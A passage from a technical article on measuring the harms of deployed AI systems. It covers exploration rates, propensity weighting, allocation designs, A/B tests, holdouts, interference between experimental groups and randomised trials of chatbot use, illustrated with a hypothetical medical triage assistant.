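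Finishing quickly matters a great deal for this question. In a service with 2,000 patients a day, the study lasts 199 days at a 1% exploration rate and 42 days at 5%. Until it ends, the assistant keeps sending low-risk patients home, which causes about eight more hospitalisations a day than referral would. That adds up to roughly 1,580 extra hospitalisations during the slower study and 320 during the faster one. The 1% rate would therefore be a bad choice here, even though it looks cautious, provided the operator has the appointments to act on the result.

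### Rare harms

Rare harms take far more traffic to detect. Suppose one action doubles the rate of some injury from 1 to 2 in 100,000. An even split between the two actions detects this with 80% power after about 4.7 million cases. If only 1% of cases get the harmful action, the same power takes about 158 million cases. The smaller share reduces the expected number of extra injuries from 24 to 16, but the study takes 34 times as many cases.

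No allocation gets that number much below 16. However many people receive the safer action, the estimate remains at least as noisy as the rate in the harmful group, so that group must contain at least 7.85 × *μ*/Δ² people, where *μ* is their rate of harm. Each of them bears an added risk of Δ, which makes the expected number of extra injuries at least

7.85 × *μ*/Δ.

When the rate doubles, *μ* is twice Δ and the minimum is 15.7 extra injuries. A rarer injury makes the study longer but does not change this minimum. A tenfold increase would be detected after about 9 extra injuries, and a 10% increase only after about 86. If the outcome is death, these numbers are a strong reason to study a milder and more common outcome instead, even though such a surrogate may be misleading.

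The calculation changes if the harmful action is already in use. If 1% of people get the safer action, it takes about 80 million cases to detect the difference. By then, exploration has prevented 8 injuries, while the other 99% of people have suffered about 790 injuries that the safer action would have prevented.

### The most precise design favours harmful actions

Operators can reduce the traffic they need by choosing the exploration probabilities well. Douglas and colleagues work out the best probabilities for several cases, which differ in what the operator already knows. Equal probabilities are safest when the operator knows neither the policy nor the outcome rates, because the worst case is a policy that always takes the action that appears least in the log. An operator who knows the policy but not the outcome rates gets the best worst-case result by running the policy itself.

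When both are known, their square-root formula, described earlier, comes from minimising this sum in each case:

Σ *π*(*a*)² *μ*(*a*) / *p*(*a*), with the probabilities *p*(*a*) adding up to 1.

At the minimum, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another must leave the sum unchanged. This means that *π*²*μ*/*p*² is the same for every action, and therefore

*p*(*a*) is proportional to *π*(*a*) × √*μ*(*a*).

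Choosing probabilities well matters most when there are many actions. In the simulation where 1,000 concentrated cases matched 100,000 uniform ones, the policy used only ten of 10,000 actions, so only about 100 of the uniform cases involved an action the policy used.

Douglas and colleagues prove that when the outcome is a reward, collecting a log this way yields at least as much of it, on average, as running the policy directly. If the outcome is a harm, the same proof shows that collecting the log does at least as much harm, on average, as deploying the policy. One of their examples has two actions with outcome rates of 90% and 10%, and a policy that takes the 90% action one time in ten. The formula raises that action's share to 25%. If the outcome is an injury, running the policy would injure 18% of people, while collecting data to evaluate it would injure 30%.

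In the triage example, the formula recommends sending 55% of patients home to evaluate an even split. This would cause 61 more hospitalisations per 100,000 patients than the even split itself, and the study would need only about 1% fewer cases. The formula also assumes that the operator knows the harm rates in advance. If nobody has yet recorded an injury from some action, its estimated harm rate is zero, so the formula gives it no exploration and overlap fails. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling noisy estimates towards the average across actions, which would avoid this.

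Statisticians call the underlying rule Neyman allocation, and designers of clinical trials have met the same problem. *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation* (2025), a paper on cancer trials, warns that Neyman allocation can favour the worst treatment when outcomes are yes-or-no. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) compared it with an equal split for trials of 50 and 250 patients. Patients did worse under Neyman allocation whenever the inferior treatment's success rate was the closer of the two to 50%, which is always the case for a harm that affects fewer than half of patients.

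*Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) questions whether Neyman allocation maximises power, and points out that a balanced split doesn't require estimating unknown rates.

Other designs include the harm in the calculation. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) reviews allocations that minimise the expected number of treatment failures while keeping enough power. For two actions with harm rates *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, this means minimising *n*₁*μ*₁ + *n*₂*μ*₂ while holding the variance, *μ*₁(1 − *μ*₁)/*n*₁ + *μ*₂(1 − *μ*₂)/*n*₂, constant. The solution makes each group's size proportional to √(1 − *μ*), the square root of its rate of avoiding harm. This design would give home advice to 49.4% of high-risk triage patients. When harms are rare, the split is almost exactly even, so an operator who wants to minimise all injuries during a study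 can assign the two actions with equal probability. Giving the more harmful action a smaller share makes sense when the alternative is to give everyone the safer action, because then only the extra injuries count.

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that researchers report measures of patient benefit less often than statistical measures, although helping patients is a common reason for using response-adaptive designs. An operator comparing exploration designs should list the expected number of people harmed alongside the standard error.

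### Propensity floors

Giving every action an equal probability is often too dangerous, but giving some actions very small probabilities makes the estimates too noisy. Li and colleagues recommend randomising close to the existing policy, because uniform choice is risky unless every action is known to be reasonable, and because an improved policy will probably resemble the current one. They also recommend setting a minimum probability to keep the weights from becoming enormous. Before showing users any results in their study of Bing's spelling corrections, they limited the damage by adjusting the randomisation until a quality score based on human judges' labels did not fall much.

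If the system can't respect a floor when it chooses actions, Li and colleagues suggest imposing one afterwards, by replacing any smaller propensity with the floor when calculating the weights. They describe the resulting bias as small, but it can reverse which policy looks safer. Suppose the triage operator explores at 1% and then applies a floor of 5%. Patients who got the unusual advice now count for a fifth of what they should. The estimated harm rate falls from 3.6% to 1.68% for universal home advice and from 2.4% to 1.76% for universal referral, so home advice looks slightly safer. A floor applied when the system chooses actions doesn't cause this bias, because the logged propensities remain correct.

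Douglas and colleagues give a condition under which exploring an action is certain to reduce the mean squared error, compared with never trying it. Roughly, the log must be large enough to contain more than one positive outcome from that action. In a log of 100,000 cases, giving home advice to high-risk patients with a probability of 0.04% is enough. For an injury that affects 2 in 100,000 people, a log of a million cases would need a probability above 5%. Below that, never trying the action may give a smaller error, because an estimate of zero is close to a very small rate. Mean squared error is therefore a poor guide to exploring rare hazards, and Douglas and colleagues set aside solutions that never try an action because those solutions reveal nothing about the policy.

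### Meta's four-group study

Exploration can lower the quality of a service, but the data it produces can improve the service's model. The noise in Bing's ad reserves had no significant effect on clicks or revenue, though that comparison did not measure the value of the data. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measured the harm and the benefit of exploration separately on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, where exploration meant showing videos from creators the user had not engaged with before. The system chose these creators by Thompson sampling, which picks each option about as often as it is likely to be the best one, given the results so far. It also filtered out low-quality creators.

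The researchers compared four groups of users for four weeks. In two of the groups, about 6% of the videos shown were exploratory, and the other two groups saw no exploratory videos. Within each pair, one group's videos came from a ranking model trained with exploration data and the other's from a model trained without it. The researchers kept the two training sets the same size so that the model with exploration data would not benefit from having more examples.

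| Exploratory videos shown | Model trained on exploration data | Engagement | Strong creator connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Baseline | Baseline |
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

A strong connection means that a user engaged with the same creator at least a certain number of times within a certain period. Meta did not publish the number or the period.

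Showing exploratory videos reduced engagement by 0.53%, and learning from them raised it by 0.28%. The combined effect would be a 0.25% loss, so the neutral result for users who got both may hide a small loss. Connections increased much more with both than with either alone, presumably because the retrained model could use what users had discovered.

If a single model trained on all the data had chosen every user's videos, the test would have missed the benefit of exploration. Users without exploratory videos would have shared in the improvement, so comparing the two groups would have shown only the loss from showing exploratory videos. An operator studying harm could use the same four groups with injuries or complaints as the outcome. The group with exploration but no retraining would show the direct harm, and the group with the improved model but no exploration would show how much harm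 the new knowledge prevents. Meta's engagement figures can't replace either measurement, since a video can hold a viewer's attention and still do harm.

The study also shows that the downsides and benefits of exploration can fall on different people. Users who got the improved model but saw no exploratory videos had only the benefits.

### Experiments or continuous exploration

An operator can explore continuously across the whole service, or run separate experiments with fixed participants and an end date. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, base this choice on the operator's exploration budget. They study an operator whose policy comes from a simulator fitted to old data, when the world may have changed since. An operator with no budget can keep the old policy or update the simulator from the policy's own logs.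 One with an unlimited budget explores everywhere. One with a limited budget uses the simulator to calculate the expected loss from each proposed experiment and runs only those that fit the budget.

The researchers simulated 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, where a mistake meant ordering stock that did not sell. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the old policy by more than about 3%. The differences were much larger when mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at many machines. In the cases where the shift was hardest to detect from the logs, the median gain was 72% with experiments, 51% with updating from logs, 50% with Thompson sampling and 35% with another exploration strategy, which favours little-tried actions.

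When mistakes caused large losses and nothing had changed, experiments usually lost about 2% of the old policy's value. The strategy that favours little-tried actions lost 16–30%, and Thompson sampling lost 87–96%. These gaps probably overstate the disadvantage of continuous exploration, because the researchers ran each exploring strategy at a single setting but chose the experiments' settings separately for each type of world. Still, continuous exploration has no natural stopping point, and it can keep causing losses after there is nothing left to learn.

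Updating from logs cannot reveal a change in an action that nobody takes. In one of the paper's examples, an untried action steadily improves while the policy never tries it, and the loss from ignoring it grows with the square of time. But checking has an unavoidable price. If nothing has changed and each trial of the worse action costs at least *c*, any method that detects a real change has an expected loss of at least

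*c* × (power − false alarm rate).

For high-risk triage patients, *c* is 0.04 hospitalisations, so with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate the minimum harm is 0.03 hospitalisations. The actual harm is usually far higher, as the 14 hospitalisations in the triage study show, because one patient's outcome reveals very little about a risk. The bound is useful mainly because it proves that a strict enough limit on harm makes detection impossible. An operator who allows no exploration of an action also chooses not to find out whether it has become safer or more dangerous.

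Errors in a simulator carry over to any budget calculated with it. An operator who believed that home advice added 2 points of risk for high-risk patients, when it really added 4, would approve the triage study expecting 7 extra hospitalisations and cause 14. Parikh and colleagues prove that the real loss can exceed the simulated one by an amount proportional to the simulator's errors. They also found that choosing tests at random worked about as well as ranking them by simulated benefit. The simulator was more useful for deciding whether to test at all and for estimating the loss from testing.

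Sometimes the operator cannot redesign the randomisation but can decide how much data to collect from each of several existing systems, such as different versions of a tool used in different clinics. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) gives a rule for taking each new case from the source that most reduces, per unit of cost, the largest variance among the estimates for the policies of interest. The weights use the combined probabilities of all the sources, so an action that one system never takes is not a problem if another takes it often enough.

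Biswas and Zhu tested the rule on simulated outcomes based on a trial of HIV treatments with 2,139 patients. With the largest budget, the rule's worst error was 11–18% lower than those of three simpler plans, one of which bought only from the cheapest source. In another simulation, buying only the cheapest data roughly doubled the error. The rule does not depend on the final budget, so the data remain well balanced even if a safety limit ends the study early. An operator could use expected injuries in place of the price of each case, but the rule requires these figures in advance, and measuring an action's harm is often the purpose of the study.

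### The ethical objection and the reply

In the triage study, about 14 people go to hospital because a random draw sent them home when the assistant would have referred them. They gain nothing from the draw, and a doctor could have predicted that some of them would suffer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the risks of exploration to those of releasing an untested system. Its example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was not a customer and had not agreed to take part in a test.

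The main reply is that deploying a system without measuring its effects also exposes people to risk, usually more of them, and nobody learns anything from it. Meyer (2015) calls the failure to see this the "A/B illusion" and argues that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested choice on everyone. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer goes further, arguing that health systems, businesses and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment because they control who gets what.

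Many people seem to object to experiments that compare policies. MindBlog's *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (2019) describes 16 studies by Meyer's team with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment to compare them. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, many participants objected that nobody had asked for consent to the experiment. Fewer than 1% raised consent when a leader imposed an untested policy on everyone, also without asking for consent.

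Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the finding. They retested seven of the nine scenarios and report that the aversion disappears in all seven once a problem in the statistical analysis is corrected. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. A survey can't settle what is ethical, but this result suggests that an operator could sensibly ask whether it would be acceptable to give everyone in the group the worst action in the experiment.

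Referring low-risk patients easily passes this test. The assistant already sends them home, referral is the more cautious action, and without the study any harm from sending them home would continue unmeasured. Sending high-risk patients home fails the test, and the reply about unmeasured deployment doesn't apply because the current assistant never sends these patients home.

The answer could change if the operator were about to start sending high-risk patients home anyway, perhaps because appointments were running out. Giving home advice to 20,000 of them would cause 800 extra hospitalisations. A study run beforehand might prevent most of those, though it would cause 14 itself. But an operator who can cancel the plan without a study should do that instead. The ethical case for exploring a dangerous action depends heavily on what would happen without the study, and operators have an incentive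 to describe that alternative as worse than it is.

### Consent, exclusions and stopping limits

Asking for consent reduces the traffic available and may change the estimand. If 30% of triage patients agree, the study with 5% exploration needs about 122,000 patients instead of 36,500, assuming that those who agree have the same risks as the rest. But patients who feel very ill may be more likely to refuse, in which case the result describes only the people who agreed. Consent also can't cover everyone at risk, because a patient who agrees to stay at home with an infection can't agree on behalf of the household.

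Some actions should be excluded, such as home advice for patients with chest pain. The operator should report how many patients each exclusion covers, because the study will not measure the effect of the excluded action on them. The risk of an untried action is harder to estimate because there are no logs of it. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) proposes trying new actions only through policies that, with high probability, perform better than a chosen threshold, such as the current policy's performance. The method checks this on data held back from training, and if a policy fails, it makes the next version more similar to the current policy.

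A system can meet a threshold on average performance while harming a small group. Exploring at 5% raises the triage service's overall hospitalisation rate only from 2.80% to 2.82%, partly because fewer low-risk patients go to hospital. Among high-risk patients, the rate rises from 8% to 8.2%. The net increase of 7 hospitalisations combines 14 extra among high-risk patients with 7 avoided among low-risk patients. A budget should therefore set a separate limit for each risk group. It should also limit how often one person can receive an exploratory action, because at 5% someone who uses the app ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one.

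The operator also needs a rule for stopping early in case the action is more dangerous than expected. The 5% study sends 365 high-risk patients home, and at a 12% risk about 44 of them go to hospital, give or take 6. The operator might stop the study at 57 hospitalizations. If the true risk were 20%, the study would reach that limit after about 285 patients, provided each outcome were known immediately.

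But outcomes take up to 30 days to appear. With 2,000 patients a day and a 5% rate, 20 high-risk patients go home daily and the study ends in about 18 days, before any of them has completed follow-up. Many of the hospitalisations that should stop the study would happen after it had ended. At 1%, only 4 high-risk patients go home each day and the study lasts 88 days, so the operator has full results for the earliest patients before the last two thirds are sent home. When the size of the harm is uncertain, the operator should limit the number of exposed patients whose outcomes are still unknown. A limit of 100 at a time would allow just over 3 a day, or a rate of about 0.8%.

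## Live experiments and long-running holdouts

Randomising single actions works well when each action takes effect soon and affects only the person who receives it, but less well when effects build up. For example, a patient whom the triage assistant has told five times to stay at home may stop reporting new symptoms. To measure this from the logs, an analyst needs high-risk patients who got home advice five times in a row by chance. At a propensity of 0.10, that happens to one patient in 100,000, so even if all 20,000 high-risk patients used the app five times, the log would probably contain no such case. An experiment that assigns each patient to one policy for a year avoids the problem, because the analyst can compare whole histories instead of single decisions.

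Comparing the assistant with having no AI also requires this kind of experiment. The earlier estimate, that the assistant causes 20 fewer hospitalisations per 100,000 than nurses do, relied on the assumption that nurses choose at random within each risk group. If the operator sends a random group of patients to real nurses, the analyst doesn't have to assume anything about how nurses choose.

### Patients, clinics or weeks

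Sometimes even whole patients are too small a unit. Nurses who use the assistant for some patients may carry its habits over to the rest, and all patients compete for the same appointments. Randomising whole clinics keeps most of these effects within one group, but it makes the estimate less precise. If each clinic has *m* patients and the outcomes of two patients at the same clinic have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of

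1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 1,000 patients per clinic, a correlation of 0.001 between patients in the same clinic doubles the variance. The same formula applies when an operator randomises users and records many outcomes for each. If 1,000 users each rate 100 replies, and ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the 100,000 ratings give about as much information as 3,300 independent ones.

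An operator with a single site can run a switchback experiment, which alternates between policies over time. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, warn that one period can affect the next and that behaviour changes with the season. In the triage service, a week of referring everyone would fill the doctors' diaries, so the following week's patients would wait longer under either policy. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, add that switchbacks need a lot of traffic for short periods. A dangerous new version would therefore affect many people at once.

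### Rollouts, A/B tests and holdouts

A staged rollout gives a new version to a small share of users, then to larger shares if nothing goes wrong. An A/B test runs two versions side by side, usually for a few weeks. A holdout keeps a small random group off a system or feature for months or years while everyone else has it. In a triage service with 2,000 patients a day, where about 2.9% go to hospital, the three designs have very different sensitivity:

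| Design | Patients in the smaller group | Change in hospitalisation rate detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout to 1% for a week | 140 | More than 4 points |
| A/B test, half and half, for four weeks | 28,000 | 0.4 points |
| Holdout of 5% for a year | 36,500 | 0.25 points |

The rollout can catch gross faults, such as a version that tells patients with chest pain to stay at home, but staff will usually find these by reading cases. Only about four of the 140 patients would go to hospital anyway, too few to reveal a moderate increase. Their outcomes also take 30 days to arrive, and by then a typical rollout has reached everybody.

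Pooling data from different stages of a rollout can create a false alarm. Suppose 1% of patients get the new version in the first week and 50% in the second, and a flu outbreak raises the hospitalisation rate from 2.5% to 3.5% for everyone between the two weeks. Pooled over both weeks, the hospitalisation rate is 3.48% for the new version and 2.84% for the old one. The versions are equally safe, but the new one looks worse because most of its patients came in the second week. Comparing the versions within each week removes the error.

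An A/B test with fixed shares does not have this problem. But it measures the average effect over the weeks it runs, so it can miss slow effects. It also misses any harm the operator does not record, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first alarming one raises the false alarm rate, unless the analysis accounts for the repeated checks.

A holdout can detect slow effects such as lost skills or growing dependence. But it measures the combined effect of everything the operator has released since it began, so it cannot show which release caused the harm. The people in it also go without any benefit the system brings.

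The assistant's new version causes 40 more hospitalisations per 100,000 than its predecessor, and none of these designs would detect the increase. An evenly split A/B test would need about 5.4 million patients and take more than seven years.

### Weighting cases by how much the versions disagree

Most of the noise in that test comes from patients for whom the version makes no difference. The ordinary comparison includes every low-risk hospitalisation, for example, and chance puts more of them in one group than in the other. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, shows how to remove this noise. The method treats the whole A/B test as a single policy that mixes the two versions, then applies the difference weighting described earlier for logs. If a share *s* of patients get version A and the rest get version B, the weight of a logged action is

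*w* = (*π*A − *π*B) / (*sπ*A + (1 − *s*)*π*B),

where *π*A and *π*B are the probabilities that each version would take that action for that patient. The estimate is the average of *w* times the outcome over both groups together. It no longer matters which group a patient was in, only what advice the patient received.

In the triage test, with *s* at one half, the weights are:

| Patient and advice | New version | Previous version | Weight |
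|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, home | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Low risk, referral | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| High risk, home | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| High risk, referral | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Among 100,000 patients, 1,500 high-risk patients get home advice and 180 of them go to hospital, which contributes 120 to the estimate after weighting. The 18,500 high-risk patients who get a referral have 1,480 hospitalisations, which contribute −80. The total is 40, which is correct, and its standard error is 9, compared with 105 for the ordinary difference between the groups, so the test needs about 41,000 patients instead of 5.4 million.

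Jeunen proves that the weighted estimate, with the best additive baseline subtracted from the outcomes, never has a higher variance than the ordinary one. For a given action, the average squared weight falls by

*π*A*π*B / [*s*(1 − *s*)(*sπ*A + (1 − *s*)*π*B)²],

which is zero only if one of the versions never takes the action. If the versions never take the same action, as with home advice for all and referral for all, the method gives the same result as an ordinary A/B test. At the other extreme, Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, consider a test of two identical policies. The ordinary estimate still varies as much as ever, but a weighted one is always exactly zero.

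In Jeunen's simulations of ranked lists, weighting with a baseline was always less noisy than an ordinary A/B test, but weighting without one became noisier than the A/B test when the two rankings differed a lot. All the evidence comes from simulations, so the size of the gain in a real service is uncertain.

The method requires both versions' probabilities for every logged case, so the operator has to compute what the other version would have done. It also works for deterministic versions, giving cases a weight of zero when the versions agree. The versions must affect patients only through the recorded action. If the new version gives the same advice in a more reassuring tone, the method gives those patients a weight of zero and misses any harm from the tone. When one person receives many actions, the probability ratios multiply, so even similar versions can soon have very different probabilities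 of producing the same history. Sakhi and colleagues limit the ratios and use data from the other group to correct the resulting bias.

Jeunen also finds that an uneven split can be more precise than an even one. In one simulation, giving 81% of traffic to the more exploratory policy cut the variance by 18%. But as with exploration probabilities, the most precise choice can cause more harm. In the triage test, the most precise split would give every patient the new version.

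In this example the operator could skip the live test, because the previous version already sends some high-risk patients home. About 61,000 of its logged cases would give the same power without exposing anyone to the new version. A live test is worth running when the new version takes actions that the old one never took, or when the operator doubts the logged propensities. The unweighted difference between the groups does not depend on those propensities, so the operator can use it to check the weighted estimate.

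### Randomising whether a professional sees the advice

When randomising a professional's decisions would be illegal or unsafe, the operator can instead randomise whether the professional sees the AI's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who had to decide whether to release arrested people on a signature or require cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from age and criminal history. The arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen the recommendation, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

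The researchers wanted to know whether the recommendation reduced the judge's mistakes. They counted bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well after a simple release, which nobody can observe once the judge has required bail. But the *change* in such mistakes can still be measured. Suppose nurses see 1,000 triage patients without the assistant's advice and another 1,000 with it:

| | Sent home | Of these, hospitalised | Of these, not hospitalised |
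|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| With advice | 750 | 20 | 730 |

Because the groups are random, they contain about the same number of patients who would avoid hospital if sent home. The nurses sent home 44 more of these patients when they saw the advice, so they must have referred about 44 fewer of them. They also sent home six more patients who later went to hospital. By this measure, the advice helps only if one such hospitalisation is no worse than about seven unnecessary referrals.

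The measure counts a hospitalisation after home advice as a mistake even if a referral would not have prevented it, which is a weakness when estimating harm. In the triage example, referral prevents only a third of these hospitalisations. An operator who mainly cares about hospitalisations can compare the total number in the two groups, including those among referred patients.

In the bail study, the judge followed the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it (standard error 2.0). But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of mistakes across 1,891 first-arrest cases, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the recommendation. These are interim results from one county and one risk score, but they show that advice can change decisions without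 improving them.

The experiment included no cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only put bounds on what the outcomes of such decisions would have been. The bounds are narrow where the judge's decisions usually match the score's recommendations. They were narrow enough to show that following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

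Randomising by case assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. A professional who sees advice on half of the cases may still learn from it or come to rely on it, which would change decisions in the other half. To measure habituation or lost skills, an operator has to randomise professionals or whole clinics and follow them for months.

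### When the groups affect each other

An A/B test can also fail when each version is trained on data that the other produced. Many recommenders retrain continuously on data pooled from all users, so each version's performance depends partly on the other's data. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They found evidence of it in an experiment on a large recommender, which introduced an algorithm promoting recently published content in some countries but not others. In the countries without the new algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher where people's viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries.

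Sharing data between the two versions usually makes them look more alike than they are. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, notes that pooled training and shared popularity scores would both shift the control group's recommendations towards those of the treated group. Only 10% of users in that study received the treatment, which limits the problem but does not remove it. If the treatment were harmful, the control group would share some of the harm, so the measured difference would be too small.

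Li, Wang and Wang show that pooling can also make the worse version look better. Suppose one triage assistant always gives the advice with the best record so far, while another occasionally tries the alternative. Alone, the first might settle on telling high-risk patients to stay home after a lucky start and never discover its mistake. In an A/B test with pooled data, it learns from the second assistant's exploration without exposing its own patients to the risk. It therefore looks safer, and the operator launches it for everyone, which ends the exploration it was learning from. In their model, the true gap between two such algorithms grows in proportion to time, while the measured gap has the wrong sign and grows only with the logarithm of time. The measured gap has the correct sign when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much.

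They suggest using the rollout as a check. If overall results get worse as more users move to the version that did better in the test, that version is probably the worse one.

Pooled data can also bring back confounding. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which one version uses information that the other ignores. In triage, for example, one assistant might refer breathless patients while another has no record of breathlessness. If the second trains on the first's cases, it might wrongly learn that referral is dangerous. Training each version on its own log solves this but leaves each with less data.

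Having less data can make both versions worse, and Brennan and colleagues warn that the effect is worse for the smaller group. An operator can avoid the imbalance by running the test on two equal groups and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. The operator can also assign clusters of similar users to the same version, so that each version learns mostly from its own users. Freezing both models during the test is often the simplest way to measure the harm of a particular version. The result then applies to those two models and not to how they would develop through retraining.

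Freezing the models does not help when people affect each other directly. If an A/B test compares the assistant with referral for everyone, the extra referrals lengthen waits for both groups, so any harm from waiting largely cancels out of the difference between them. Randomising whole clinics reduces this problem only if few patients move between clinics.

### Splitting the content as well as the users

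On a video platform, the two groups also share a catalogue. If one algorithm helps an obscure video become popular, users of the other algorithm will see it too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that Google used on a short-video platform with billions of users. Each group gets a different 5% of users and a different 5% of videos, and users see only their own group's videos. The shares of users and videos have to match, because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would barely change it. All videos from one creator usually go to the same group.

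The researchers used the design to test an algorithm that reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. In the group with the algorithm, 58.5% more videos received over 1,000 positive interactions within a week of leaving these slots, and 53.8% more passed 10 million within three months. An ordinary A/B test could not have measured either figure. A platform could use the same design to count how many harmful videos each algorithm helps reach a large audience, a harm that builds up in the catalogue and not in any one user's history.

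Pinterest tried this design but decided not to rely on it. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give three reasons. Splitting content consistently across search and two recommendation products is too expensive. Users who see only a small part of the catalogue behave differently, so the test cannot accurately measure effects on ordinary users. The smaller catalogue also makes the product worse, which limits how many tests can run at once.

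Pinterest instead runs a long holdout in which one group sees only content created before the experiment began. The other group also sees new content, but the company randomly removes an equal amount from its catalogue so that the groups differ in the freshness of their content but not the amount. According to Gudmundsson and colleagues, showing new content reduces engagement at first and increases it later, so a short test could have given the wrong answer. In 2025 the holdout showed that new content increased shopping sessions by 18.5%. The company also reports that the gain in successful sessions in North America was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024, but it does not report the size of the gain.

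The same approach could measure whether new content makes a platform more harmful. The result would need to be reported with a date, because the holdout group's content gets older every month, and after two years the comparison is with a catalogue that no operator would offer.

### Two trials of chatbot use

The comparison with no AI is hardest to arrange for general chatbots, because so many people already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they were in the same study and fewer participants would drop out.

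Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (*p* = 0.03). Two weeks after the study, the difference was 0.16. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect does not seem to depend on treating it as a companion. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

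The effect is small and its size is uncertain. The *p*-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3. When a study finds a significant effect much smaller than the one it was designed to detect, the estimate is more likely to be exaggerated, although repeated surveys made this estimate more precise. More people also dropped out of the control group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%). By a rough calculation, the extra dropouts could explain the whole result only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed. That seems unlikely, and the researchers got similar results after reweighting for dropout, but a smaller difference could explain part of the result.

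The trial measures the effect of stopping on regular users. This may differ from the effect of having started, because people may have lost contact with friends since they started or may enjoy a break. The trial also covers only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most.

In *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones.

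The trial cannot show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one, because every group used it. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how much to use it. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, which would make loneliness a confounder, like health in the triage logs.

Neither trial can identify the harm of a particular model version, because neither assigned people to different versions. Zhao and colleagues blocked every assistant at once for the fourteen-day group, so their trial can't distinguish the effects of a safer model from those of a more dangerous one. To compare two versions, a company would have to assign existing users to one or the other for several weeks and survey them about loneliness. If the versions differed by 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the deactivation effect, a trial with two equal groups would need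 about 78,500 people in total for 80% power, or somewhat fewer with a survey beforehand. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but outside researchers would also need its help to control which version each person gets.

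## What can be learned when nothing was randomised

Someone investigating a past harm, or a company with three years of logs from a deterministic model, often has neither recorded propensities nor a live experiment. Several methods can still estimate the harm, but each relies on an assumption about how the system, its users or the outcome behaves instead of on randomisation.

### Adjusting for everything the system used

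If the triage operator had lost the propensities but kept each patient's risk group, an analyst could estimate them by counting how often each group got home advice. But unlike propensities from a random draw, estimated ones balance only the causes the analyst included.

With hundreds of inputs, the analyst needs a model to predict the propensities, and the model will make errors. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2021), in *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, reduce the resulting bias with a doubly robust estimator, in which small errors in both the propensity and outcome models cause only a very small bias. They split the log into parts, fit both models on all but one part, apply them to the remaining part, and repeat this for each part so that every case counts in the final estimate.

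The researchers tested this at CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company that had randomly assigned users to different algorithms for choosing an ad's design. They used one algorithm's log to predict another's click rate, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Their predictions had smaller errors than those from IPS and an ordinary doubly robust estimator, whether or not they used the known propensities. The setting was favourable because algorithms of this type usually keep trying several options and no professional was overruling them.

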